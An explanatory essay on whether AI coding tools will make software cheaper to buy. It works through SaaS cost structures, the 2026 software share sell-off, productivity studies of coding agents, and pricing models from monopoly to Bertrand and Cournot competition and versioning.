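# Will AI Coding Tools Make Software Cheaper to Buy?

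## The costs behind a program and the two claims about its price

AI coding tools write, test and repair programs from instructions in ordinary language. The most capable of them, coding agents, plan a piece of work and carry it through many steps with little supervision. Because these tools reduce the skilled labour needed to make software, many investors, managers and customers expect software to become cheaper to buy. Others expect prices to hold or rise. The dispute is mostly an economic one about whether savings in production costs reach the buyer, and it starts with which costs the tools reduce.

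### What a program costs its seller

This section uses the example of an imaginary program that keeps appointment books for dental practices, with round numbers for its figures. The seller runs the program on rented computers, the practices open it in a web browser, and each practice pays $100 a month for as long as it wants the service. This arrangement is called software as a service, or SaaS, and much business software is now sold this way.

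| Cost | What the money buys | When the seller pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Writing, testing and releasing the program | Once, however many practices sign up | $2 million |
| Maintenance | Repairing faults, closing security holes, keeping up with changes in the law | Every year, at much the same level for few customers or many | $400,000 a year |
| Copying | Opening the existing program to one more practice | For each practice | Almost nothing |
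| Running | Hosting, payment fees, support | For each practice, every month | $20 a month |
| Selling | Advertising, demonstrations, commission | Mostly once for each new practice | $600 |

Development is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same whatever the number of customers. Spread over 1,000 practices, it comes to $2,000 each, and over 10,000 practices, $200 each. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer with an existing program. Here it is $20 a month, nearly all of it running cost. It excludes selling cost, because that money goes toward winning customers, not serving them.

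The marginal cost of copying software was near zero long before AI. *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* (Nicolo, 2026) describes the traditional business as building a product once and distributing it to a million users for roughly the cost of distributing it to one. Hosting, bandwidth and payment fees were small, and sellers kept 75–85% of their revenue after paying them. AI features inside a program raise the marginal cost because the seller pays for every request to a language model.

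Coding tools mainly cut a different line of the table, development cost, along with some of the maintenance. How much they save depends on how much of the work is writing code. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* puts it at 10% of the job, with maintaining, scaling and debugging as the other 90%. That is an engineer's rule of thumb, not a measurement, and the tools could save more than a tenth because coding agents also find and correct faults. The ratio is still a good reason not to assume that a program costs nothing to provide because AI writes the code.

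If the tools halve the development cost of the dental program to $1 million, the marginal cost is still $20, and a practice that valued the program at $100 still does. The seller therefore doesn't have to charge less, and the price will fall only if the seller starts to fear losing customers at the old one.

### Margin, market power and the two extremes

The margin is the price minus the marginal cost, here $80 a month. Companies usually quote it as a percentage of the price, in this case 80%. A seller has market power when it can keep its price above marginal cost without losing most of its customers. Economists describe the range of market power using two extreme cases.

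Under perfect competition, many sellers offer identical products, buyers know every price and can switch sellers for free, and new sellers can enter freely. A seller that charges slightly more than the rest loses all its customers, so rivals undercut one another until the price reaches marginal cost, which is $20 for the dental program. At that price the seller never recovers its $2 million, so nobody who foresaw it would write the program for profit. Perfect competition in software can last only where people write the code for other reasons, as contributors to many open-source programs do when they let anyone use and change their work for free.

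A monopoly is a single seller with no close substitute. Even a monopolist faces a limit on its price, because dentists can go back to a paper diary. But if the program saves a practice $300 a month of a receptionist's time, the monopolist can charge much of that $300, and the cost of writing the code has little effect on the price.

Nearly all software sells somewhere between the two. A large margin does not by itself prove that a seller is close to monopoly, since the margin also has to cover every cost in the table that is not marginal. With 1,000 practices, the $80 monthly margins bring in $960,000 a year. After $400,000 a year for maintenance, the remaining $560,000 takes a little over four and a half years to pay back the $2 million of development and the $600,000 of selling.

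### The claim that competition will drive prices towards zero

If the development cost halves again, the payback time drops to just under three years, which may make an unattractive market attractive to a newcomer. The belief that AI will make software cheap rests on this effect. Once anyone can make a program, the argument goes, so many people will offer one that competition will push the price towards zero.

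Its best-known proponents make the case more carefully. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the digital bank Klarna, did so in a podcast interview of 16 February 2026, 20VC's *Klarna CEO* (2026). The producers titled the conversation "SaaS is Dead", and the first topic they list gives the real threat to such software as "The Switching Cost Coming Down". A switching cost is what a customer spends in money, time and risk to move to another product. If a dental practice once needed a month of staff time to move its patient records to a rival program, and an AI agent now does it in an afternoon, a cheaper rival becomes a serious threat even if it cost just as much to write. Siemiatkowski's argument is therefore about how easily customers can leave, and it would hold even if development had become no cheaper.

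The other much-quoted claim comes from a piece of fiction. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. Its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the version that the software developer Ruohang Feng adapted, capable developers can reproduce the core of a mid-sized vendor's product in weeks, so customers start asking whether to build their own. Software as a service survives because running a home-made program still costs money, but customers can now mention that alternative when their contracts come up for renewal. Meanwhile, every vendor can add features quickly, their products grow alike, and established companies end up in a "race to the bottom on pricing" against each other and against newcomers with no old cost structure to protect.

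That chain is coherent, and each link matches part of the definition of perfect competition: similar products, easy entry, and buyers who can go elsewhere. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence that any link has held.

### The claim that code was never the main thing for sale

Alex Immerman and Santiago Rodriguez work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in software companies and so has a financial interest in the answer. In *Good news* (2026), they accuse the market of treating software as a commodity whose worth lies in its code. "Code is never where the value has lived," they write. They argue that if the value were in the code, free open-source programs or cheap programmers in developing countries would have put the big vendors out of business years ago.

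Immerman and Rodriguez argue that customers pay for things that are harder to copy than code, and that a newcomer would lack even if its code were free. Companies choose Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, partly because so many add-on programs and trained administrators already exist for it. They trust established names with payments. Some vendors own data that nobody else has, and others have learned a client's habits in detail. For example, Harvey, a legal AI company, may come to know a law firm's templates, its review procedures and how a particular partner likes memos written.

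Their argument from history is strong because large margins survived decades in which cheap code was available. But although open-source code was free, customers still had to install it, adapt it and move their data across, and AI agents may make that work cheaper too. Immerman and Rodriguez partly concede this, calling switching costs "perhaps the one moat that really is going to change" and allowing that buyers may gain leverage in negotiations. They also expect real trouble for thin products that only present data a little more conveniently, and for old systems whose owners raise prices every year. They agree with Siemiatkowski that customers will find it easier to leave, but disagree with him about how much of a typical vendor's margin depended on customers being stuck.

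John Hwang, who writes a newsletter on AI in business, observed in *AI is inflationary for software prices* (2025) that most public software companies had raised prices in the previous 18 months, often by adding AI features to existing subscriptions and charging 5–10% more. Customers accepted the increases. But he also calls the period a temporary "AI windfall", in which not enough new supply has yet arrived to bring prices down. His position is therefore partly about timing, and it is consistent with prices falling later.

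A middle view is that software vendors will survive as a group but customers will still get lower prices. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, recalls a precedent from desktop publishing, which let ordinary offices do their own layout and printing. The new tools also made it easier to open a commercial print shop, and the number of American shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, though forecasters had expected them to vanish. Competition then cut margins until the trade consolidated into larger firms. One precedent is weak evidence, and print shops had to pay for paper and ink on every job, so their prices had less room to fall than software prices do.

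### The share sell-off of February 2026

The argument reached the general public when shares in software companies fell sharply at the start of 2026. Accounts differ on what triggered the fall and how large it was.

Software shares began to slide in January. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reported that a large fund of these shares, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund, lost 15% that month, its worst since 2008. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, then released plug-ins that adapt its office assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law and finance. Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, dates the release to Friday 30 January, while Kahn says the legal plug-in appeared on Monday 2 February. The heaviest selling of shares in legal and data companies came on Tuesday 3 February, and a trader at the investment bank Jefferies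 called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse".

The reported losses in market value mostly cover different periods. Kahn's figure of $285 billion is for technology shares generally over 24 hours. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives $830 billion for the software and services companies in the S&P 500 over six trading days. A day later, on 5 February, Singh and Ahmed of Reuters put the loss for the same group at about $1 trillion since 28 January. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* gives $2 trillion alongside a 32% fall from the previous September's peak, so that figure probably covers several months of decline.

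Some later accounts blame an essay by Citrini Research for the fall. INSEAD Knowledge says the essay wiped out nearly $1 trillion, but it came out on 22 February, 17 days after Reuters had reported that loss. The essay did contribute to a smaller dip the following week, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). AI was not the only cause of the larger fall. Singh and Ahmed describe investors moving money out of technology into energy, industry and consumer goods, and others selling because they had borrowed to invest.

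All of this could happen without any vendor's customers paying less, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) noted at the time that neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow, a big seller of workflow software, had missed its earnings figures or reported losing customers to AI. The shares later recovered. By 13 October a software fund was up 41% from April, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). A week earlier, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributed the rise to sharply higher earnings forecasts. Citrini Research's fictional scenario had ServiceNow's shares plunging 18% in October. The recovery counts against the scenario's timetable, but it doesn't show that software prices held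 firm, because earnings can also rise through more customers or lower costs.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement over whether software is "getting cheaper" continues because people mean different things by the phrase. They may mean that software costs less to make, that a given product with the same features sells for less, or that customers spend less on software in total.

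The dental program shows how the answers can differ. If its development cost halves but its price stays at $100, the program is no cheaper to buy. If competition then brings the price down to $80, the program is 20% cheaper. But if the practice also spends $50 on a stock-control program that nobody would have bothered to write before, its software bill rises 30%, to $130. Immerman and Rodriguez expect something of this kind when they predict that cheaper code will increase demand for it. The industry could grow much bigger, as they forecast, even if almost every product in it became cheaper.

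Total spending can also fall while prices stay the same. In Citrini Research's story, ServiceNow charges for each employee who uses its software, so large clients that cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. Hwang's evidence needs similar care. One of his examples is Notion, which makes note-taking and document software. Soon after adding AI features, the company raised the monthly price of its business plan from $15 to $20 a user. Subscribers to that plan pay a third more, but the product has also changed somewhat.

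## How much AI tools cut the cost of making software

The 50% saving in the dental example was an assumption that kept the arithmetic simple. Actual savings are hard to measure because companies don't record what a feature would have cost without AI. Researchers instead measure developers' output, and their results depend on which measure they use.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers store code and coordinate their work. A developer there saves a set of related edits as a commit. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project. Somebody reviews the proposal and merges it. When enough has changed, the project's owners publish a release, a numbered version for people to install.

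### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through all of these stages. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. They distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which spread from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code in its usual mode, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a whole task unattended, then submit a pull request.

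Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year use AI without leaving a public trace. The matched developer also had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date, because people often adopt a new tool just as they get busy. The researchers compared each developer's weekly output with that developer's own earlier average. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and its last column adds the three generations together.

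| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The gain this study reports depends on the measure and the tools included, so people can quote whichever figure suits their argument. The cumulative gain in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once supervised agents are added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. The cumulative gain is about 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Lines of code are the least useful measure because agents tend to write wordy code.

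The release figure is the closest to a finished product but also the least reliable. It leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves, and covers only developers who had published releases before. The gain was 29% among Claude Code users, but close to zero among users of Copilot's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error. The difference may come from the kind of developer who chose each tool.

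Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI to check that they were not just measuring busy periods. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging programs, raised them by 23%. Supervised agents raised them by 109%, so most of that gain seems to come from the AI.

### Why much more code yields a little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modelling production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding what to build. If people still do that work at their old speed, extra code piles up.

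How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a team short of reviewers can compensate with more code. If it is zero, the team needs code and reviewers in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, fairly close to fixed proportions.

A worked case shows what 0.25 implies. Set a team's supply of code at 1 and its human effort at 1, and give the two equal weight. The model's formula is then:

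output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If only the code doubles, code⁻³ drops to one eighth, the bracket falls to 0.5625 and output rises 21%, to 1.21. If code becomes unlimited, its term disappears, the bracket falls to 0.5 and output reaches 1.26. More code can therefore raise output by at most about 26%, and doubling it achieves most of that gain.

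The example uses equal weights for simplicity. The fitted model puts a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output, which raises the gain at a single stage to 43% for twice the code and 59% for unlimited code. But code must pass through five such stages before release. Applying the formula five times, with human effort unchanged throughout, gives only 9% more releases from unlimited code.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. This is consistent with the agents also helping to assemble commits and prepare pull requests. For simplicity, the model holds human effort fixed at every stage, but a real company could move people from writing code to reviewing it and get more out of the same tools.

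### More new apps, but no more use

The same researchers looked for the extra software in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play's monthly count had been falling, but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration. *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) counted add-on packages for the Python programming language and found no general AI-era surge until March 2026, when new packages nearly doubled from a year earlier.

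People did not use more software as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

They offer two explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that the extra apps are not very good. AI makes it cheaper to build an app that a store will accept, but developers must still test, polish and adjust it until people want it. The other is that the apps are as good as before but users can't find them. Search rankings, recommendations and people's attention don't grow with the number of apps.

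The effect on cost depends on which explanation is right. If the extra apps are poor, AI has cut the cost of publishing an app by more than the cost of making a good one. If they are good but hard to find, AI has made production cheaper, but developers have to spend the savings on winning customers. A third possibility is that users will arrive later, since the data cover barely a year of agent use.

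### What happened when researchers timed the work

Developers decide when to use AI and what to use it on, which weakens evidence from counts of output, and no matching procedure fully removes this problem. Random assignment solves it, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried it twice.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed-up.

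METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both margins of error include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

METR calls these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall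 and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten.

So the slowdown measured in early 2025 is probably out of date, and the newer evidence is too unclear to give a number. People's own estimates of the speedup are much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected this gap because AI leads people to take on quick tasks that weren't worth doing before. It suspects that even the lower range is too high. Its own staff, who know that people have overestimated the speedup in the past, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

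### Evidence from companies and newer models

Company records can cover a longer period than a trial. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software-as-a-service company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company gave its developers unlimited use of the tools and measured progress in pull requests. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

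Only part of that increase is clearly due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, and with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a rise of about 1.46 times to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across the company at once in early 2026, and some of it may also have come from AI, for instance through better review software. The researchers consider the company close to a best case.

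Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern fits METR's first trial, where the projects were mature, and it suggests that a newcomer starting from nothing saves more than an established vendor maintaining ten years of code.

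Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a smaller effect across a much larger workforce at Microsoft. Engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. The comparison group already had older AI assistants, so the 24% measures the gain from adding agents, not the whole benefit of AI.

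Models have improved a good deal since then, and the most direct test of whether that matters came from an unplanned loss of access. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Until access returned 19 days later, its users mostly fell back on Opus 4.8, an older model that scores 11 points lower on a standard coding test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of these users. Having Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Hua also found no gain from five ordinary model upgrades in 2026.

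This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests, so a better model could hardly raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. The number of merged pull requests per week has no such limit, and it rose by 2.4% after an upgrade, with a margin from −4.9% to +10.2%. But Hua measured only the first week with each new model, and a pull request that solves a harder problem still counts as one.

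Demirer and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found instead that commits by people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks rose sharply after the stronger Opus 4.5 model arrived in November 2025. Better models may well let developers write more without raising the number of changes that reach a finished product by as much. Hua's data end on 5 October 2026, so the effect of models released later that autumn is still unknown. For now, the company studies support a gain in finished changes of roughly a quarter to a half, and perhaps a doubling where conditions are very good.

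### Cheap code and a cheap product

Engineers' rule of thumb is that maintenance makes up 60–80% of what a program costs over its life, though the share depends on how long the program lasts and whether later features count as maintenance. The dental program fits this range. Maintaining it for ten years at $400,000 a year costs $4 million, or two-thirds of the $6 million total for development and maintenance. If writing code makes up a third of the original $2 million and AI cuts that third by 90%, the seller saves $600,000, a tenth of the ten-year total.

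The same calculation works for a whole company. If a software firm spends $20 of every $100 of revenue on development, and a third of that pays for writing code, coding costs $6.67 and a 90% cut saves $6. The remaining $94 still covers the rest of development, selling, support, hosting, administration and profit.

These shares are round numbers chosen for illustration. The saving does not change much across the usual estimates of the coding share. Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work over a program's life, which would make the saving $4.50 to $6.30. With the one-tenth share that INSEAD Knowledge quotes, the saving drops to $1.80. A firm that spends twice as much of its revenue on development would save twice as much.

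A second estimate uses the measured gains, so it doesn't require guessing how much of the job is coding. If each developer produces 30% more, the firm needs 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of the hours to produce the same amount. The table applies this calculation to the whole $20.

| Measured gain | Extra output per developer | Saving per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, older projects | 12% (could be chance) | $2.10 |
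| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, pull requests | 24% | $3.90 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 30% | $4.60 |
| He and colleagues, increase tied to AI | 46% | $6.30 |
| He and colleagues, if AI caused the whole increase | 109% | $10.40 |

None of these figures include the cost of the tools, which at He's company had reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026. Even a seller that passed on the whole saving could cut a $100 price only to between $90 and $98. Larger cuts would have to come from the seller's margin or from savings elsewhere in the business.

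The calculation is different for a firm that has no revenue yet. It spends nearly all its money on development, and its code is new, the kind on which He and colleagues found the larger gains.

### The reply that agents are taking over the rest

People who expect much bigger savings can answer that the calculation assumes AI will only ever help with coding. Agents already run tests, fix faults and review one another's work, so the later stages could get cheaper too. Demirer and colleagues partly agree. In their model, a tool that works close to the release raises final output more than an equally powerful tool that only writes code, and each generation of tools has reached later stages of the process. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies should use smaller teams and shift resources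 to merging, releasing and maintaining software, where the delays now are.

The shift has gone furthest in code review. At He's company, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without commenting. The company needed the automated reviews because pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

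Maintenance also shows signs of getting cheaper. Bug fixes per developer at the company rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Most maintenance is also done on older code, where they found the smallest gains.

The evidence on whether quality holds up is mixed. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, but this measure would miss many faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports worse figures from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study in which an early gain in speed came with a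 lasting rise in the complexity of the code. Complex code costs more to change, so some of today's saving on development may be lost later to maintenance. The same paper cites tests in which agents still struggled to configure and connect the many parts of a large company's systems.

If customer support takes another $10 of every $100 of revenue and AI agents halve that, the firm saves $5, nearly as much as it would from a 90% cut in coding costs. Unlike cheaper code, cheaper support also lowers the marginal cost. If support makes up $8 of the dental program's $20 monthly running cost, halving it brings the marginal cost down to $16, plus whatever the agents cost to run.

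## How sellers set a price when the number of rivals is fixed

So far the dental program's price of $100 a month has been an assumption. A real seller has to choose a price, and the best choice depends on how many customers it would win or lose at each one. Economists call that relationship the demand curve. Suppose that 10,000 practices might use the program, and that it is worth almost $100 a month to the keenest of them, a little less to the next, and so on down to nothing. With quantity in hundreds of practices, the demand curve is a straight line:

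price = 100 − quantity

At $100 nobody buys. Each $1 cut in price adds 100 practices, so 4,000 sign up at $60 and 8,000 at $20. The marginal cost, c in the formulas below, starts at $20 as before. The number of sellers is fixed in these examples, so any fall in price comes from sellers already in the market.

### One seller

A monopolist's monthly profit, before it pays for development and maintenance, is its margin times its number of customers:

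profit = (price − c) × (100 − price)

This is zero when the price equals c, because there is no margin, and zero again at $100, because there are no customers. Between those points the profit traces a symmetrical arch, so its peak lies exactly halfway:

price = (100 + c) / 2

With c at $20, the best price is $60. The seller earns $40 from each of 4,000 practices, or $160,000 a month. At $59 or $61 it would earn $159,900.

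If the marginal cost falls from $20 to zero, the best price falls from $60 to $50. The seller saves $20 per customer and passes on $10, a pass-through of 50%. It would earn $240,000 a month if it either kept the price at $60 or passed on the whole saving by charging $40. At $50, it earns $250,000. The cheaper customer support in the last section, which took the marginal cost from $20 to $16, would lower the monopoly price by only $2.

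Suppose instead that AI cuts the development cost by 90%, from $2 million to $200,000. Development is a fixed cost, so the cut raises the seller's profit by $1.8 million at every price. The most profitable price is still $60, and customers pay what they paid before. This holds for any demand curve, because a cost that is the same at every price can't affect which price is most profitable.

Cheaper development can still affect the price if the seller uses the saving to improve the product. If new features make the program worth $10 a month more to every practice, the best price rises by $5, to (110 + 20) / 2, or $65. Hwang's observation that vendors added AI features and raised prices by 5–10% fits this explanation, but it would also fit others.

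The 50% pass-through is much less general than the result about development cost. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that the share a monopolist with a constant marginal cost passes on depends only on how the demand curve bends. Baraldi and Rojas report that the share is at most 50% on a straight line, but above 100% when a 1% price rise always loses the same percentage of customers. If that percentage is 2%, the most profitable price is twice the marginal cost, so a $4 saving lowers the price by $8. Weyl and Fabinger (2008), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, complain that most of the demand curves economists use restrict pass-through without justification. The straight line is one of these convenient choices, and dentists' demand may not follow it.

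### Two sellers with the same product

Suppose there is a second seller whose program is identical and also costs $20 a month per customer to provide. Both charge $60, and each earns $80,000 a month from half the customers. If one cuts its price to $59, every practice switches to that seller, whose profit almost doubles to $159,900. The other then cuts its price to $58. Each has a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $20, where a further cut would lose money on every customer.

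The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price war in 1883. He was criticising Augustin Cournot's 1838 book *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, which models two owners of identical mineral springs. In the translation in Magnan de Bornier's *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (1992), Bertrand argues that an owner who alone cuts the price will "attract all the buyers and thus double his revenue", if the rival lets him. He saw this as a flaw in Cournot's reasoning because he could find no limit to the fall in price. Later economists put the limit at marginal cost and named this model of price competition after Bertrand.

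Two sellers are therefore enough to produce the price that perfect competition would. Twice as many practices use the program as under monopoly, and if both sellers' marginal cost falls by the same amount, the price falls by that amount too. At $20 the sellers have no margin, so neither recovers its $2 million, and each loses another $400,000 a year on maintenance. Cutting the development cost by 90% shrinks their losses but leaves the price at $20.

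The effect on price also depends on whose marginal cost falls. The consultancy RBB Economics distinguishes industry-wide cost changes from those that affect a single firm. If only one of the two sellers gets its cost down to $16, it can take the whole market by charging just under $20, and customers get almost none of the saving. Every vendor can buy AI support tools, so an industry-wide fall is more likely, at least once the slower firms have caught up.

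A price war of this kind happened in electronic telephone directories. According to *Pricing Information* (1998), lecture slides from a Berkeley course, the phone company Nynex charged $10,000 in 1986 for a disk holding the New York directory. Two other companies, ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance, then produced their own directories with the help of Chinese workers paid $3.50 a day. Their disks started at about $200 each, and competition forced the price down to marginal cost. The case is a fair precedent for AI coding, since cheap labour had made the product cheap to reproduce. But few programs are as easy to substitute for one another as accurate phone directories.

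According to the slides, when the first copy is expensive and the rest are nearly free, a market structure can last only if one firm dominates or the sellers offer different products. For example, the directory company BigBook offered maps, and the legal publisher West Publishing used its own page numbers.

Even a modest difference between products can stop a price war. Suppose one dental program suits orthodontists and the other suits everyone else, each group is half the market, and using the wrong program costs a practice $15 a month in inconvenience. If both sellers charge $40, each serves 3,000 practices and makes a profit of $60,000 a month. To win the other group, a seller would have to charge less than $25. At $24 it would make $4 each from at most 7,600 practices, or $30,400, so it leaves its rival's customers alone. Software sellers therefore have good reason to build products for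 particular trades, add features that rivals lack and avoid direct comparisons.

### Several sellers who compete less fiercely

Cournot's own model allows for prices between $60 and $20. Each seller decides how much to sell on the assumption that its rivals' sales will stay the same, and the price settles where customers buy the total. On the dental demand curve, selling one more unit earns a seller the margin, price − c. It also lowers the price by $1 on everything the seller already sells, which costs it an amount equal to its own quantity. The seller stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal, so its quantity equals its margin. With n sellers, the total quantity is n × (price − c), and the demand curve makes that total equal to 100 − price. Solving for the price gives:

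price = (100 + n × c) / (n + 1)

With one seller, this is the monopoly formula. The table applies it to larger numbers of sellers, and the last column shows what each seller earns in a year before paying for development and maintenance.

| Sellers | Price if c is $20 | Price if c is $16 | Pass-through | Yearly earnings per seller if c is $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $58.00 | 50% | $1,920,000 |
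| 2 | $46.70 | $44.00 | 67% | $853,000 |
| 4 | $36.00 | $32.80 | 80% | $307,000 |
| 9 | $28.00 | $24.40 | 90% | $77,000 |

Each extra rival lowers the price, by less each time, and raises pass-through towards 100%. The formula doesn't include development cost, so a 90% cut in that cost leaves every price in the table unchanged. The last column shows that with maintenance at $400,000 a year, four sellers would each lose money, so the lower prices in the table couldn't last at today's costs. Cheaper development and maintenance can lower the price by allowing the market to support more sellers.

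The table also assumes that the sellers act independently. Cournot pointed out that two owners who reach an agreement will charge the monopoly price. He thought that only a formal commitment could hold them to it, because each could gain for a while by breaking the agreement.

Pass-through rises with competition here partly because marginal cost is constant. Ritz shows that more competition can reduce pass-through if each extra customer costs more to serve than the last. This matters in energy, his main subject, but a software vendor pays about as much to host its eight-thousandth dental practice as its first. A vendor short of computing power for its AI features might be an exception.

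Bertrand objected to Cournot's assumption that a rival's sales would stay the same, because the rival's customers would leave for the cheaper seller. This is a serious problem for software, since a seller can supply the whole market at once, though signing up customers takes longer. Alderson (2026), in the blog post *The great software IP writedown*, finds that building software has become ten times quicker while selling it to businesses is mostly as slow as ever. If a vendor can sign up only so many practices a year, a price cut brings in customers gradually and rivals have time to respond. Cournot's model probably predicts prices better for this kind of business software, and Bertrand's for simple apps that people can replace in a minute.

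### Charging by what the product is worth

Each of these sellers charges all its customers the same price. At the monopoly price of $60, the practices that value the program most pay much less than it is worth to them. Another 4,000 practices, which value it at between $20 and $60, don't buy it, though each would have paid more than it cost to serve. A seller that could charge each practice exactly what the program is worth to it would earn $320,000 a month from the same demand curve, twice what it earns with one price.

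Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, then economists at Berkeley, recommended getting as close to this as possible. Ito (2001), in *Information Is a Service, Not a Product*, summarises their advice as basing prices on value to the customer rather than the cost of production. Customers don't volunteer what they would pay, so the usual solution is versioning, or selling several editions at different prices and letting customers choose among them.

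Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give the example of a seller of information who has 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones. The table gives what each customer would pay.

| | Impatient customer | Patient customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate information | $100 | $50 |
| Delayed information | $40 | $30 |

Copies cost the seller nothing to make. If it offers only the immediate version, its best price is $50, which all 100 customers pay, for a total of $5,000. It can earn more by charging $90 for the immediate version and $30 for a delayed one. Impatient customers value the immediate version at $100 and the delayed one at $40, so if the immediate version cost $100, they would gain $10 by buying the delayed one instead. At $90, they gain just as much from the immediate version. The seller then earns $3,600 from the 40 impatient customers and $1,800 from the other 60, or $5,400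 in total. If it could recognise each kind of customer and charge accordingly, it would earn $7,000.

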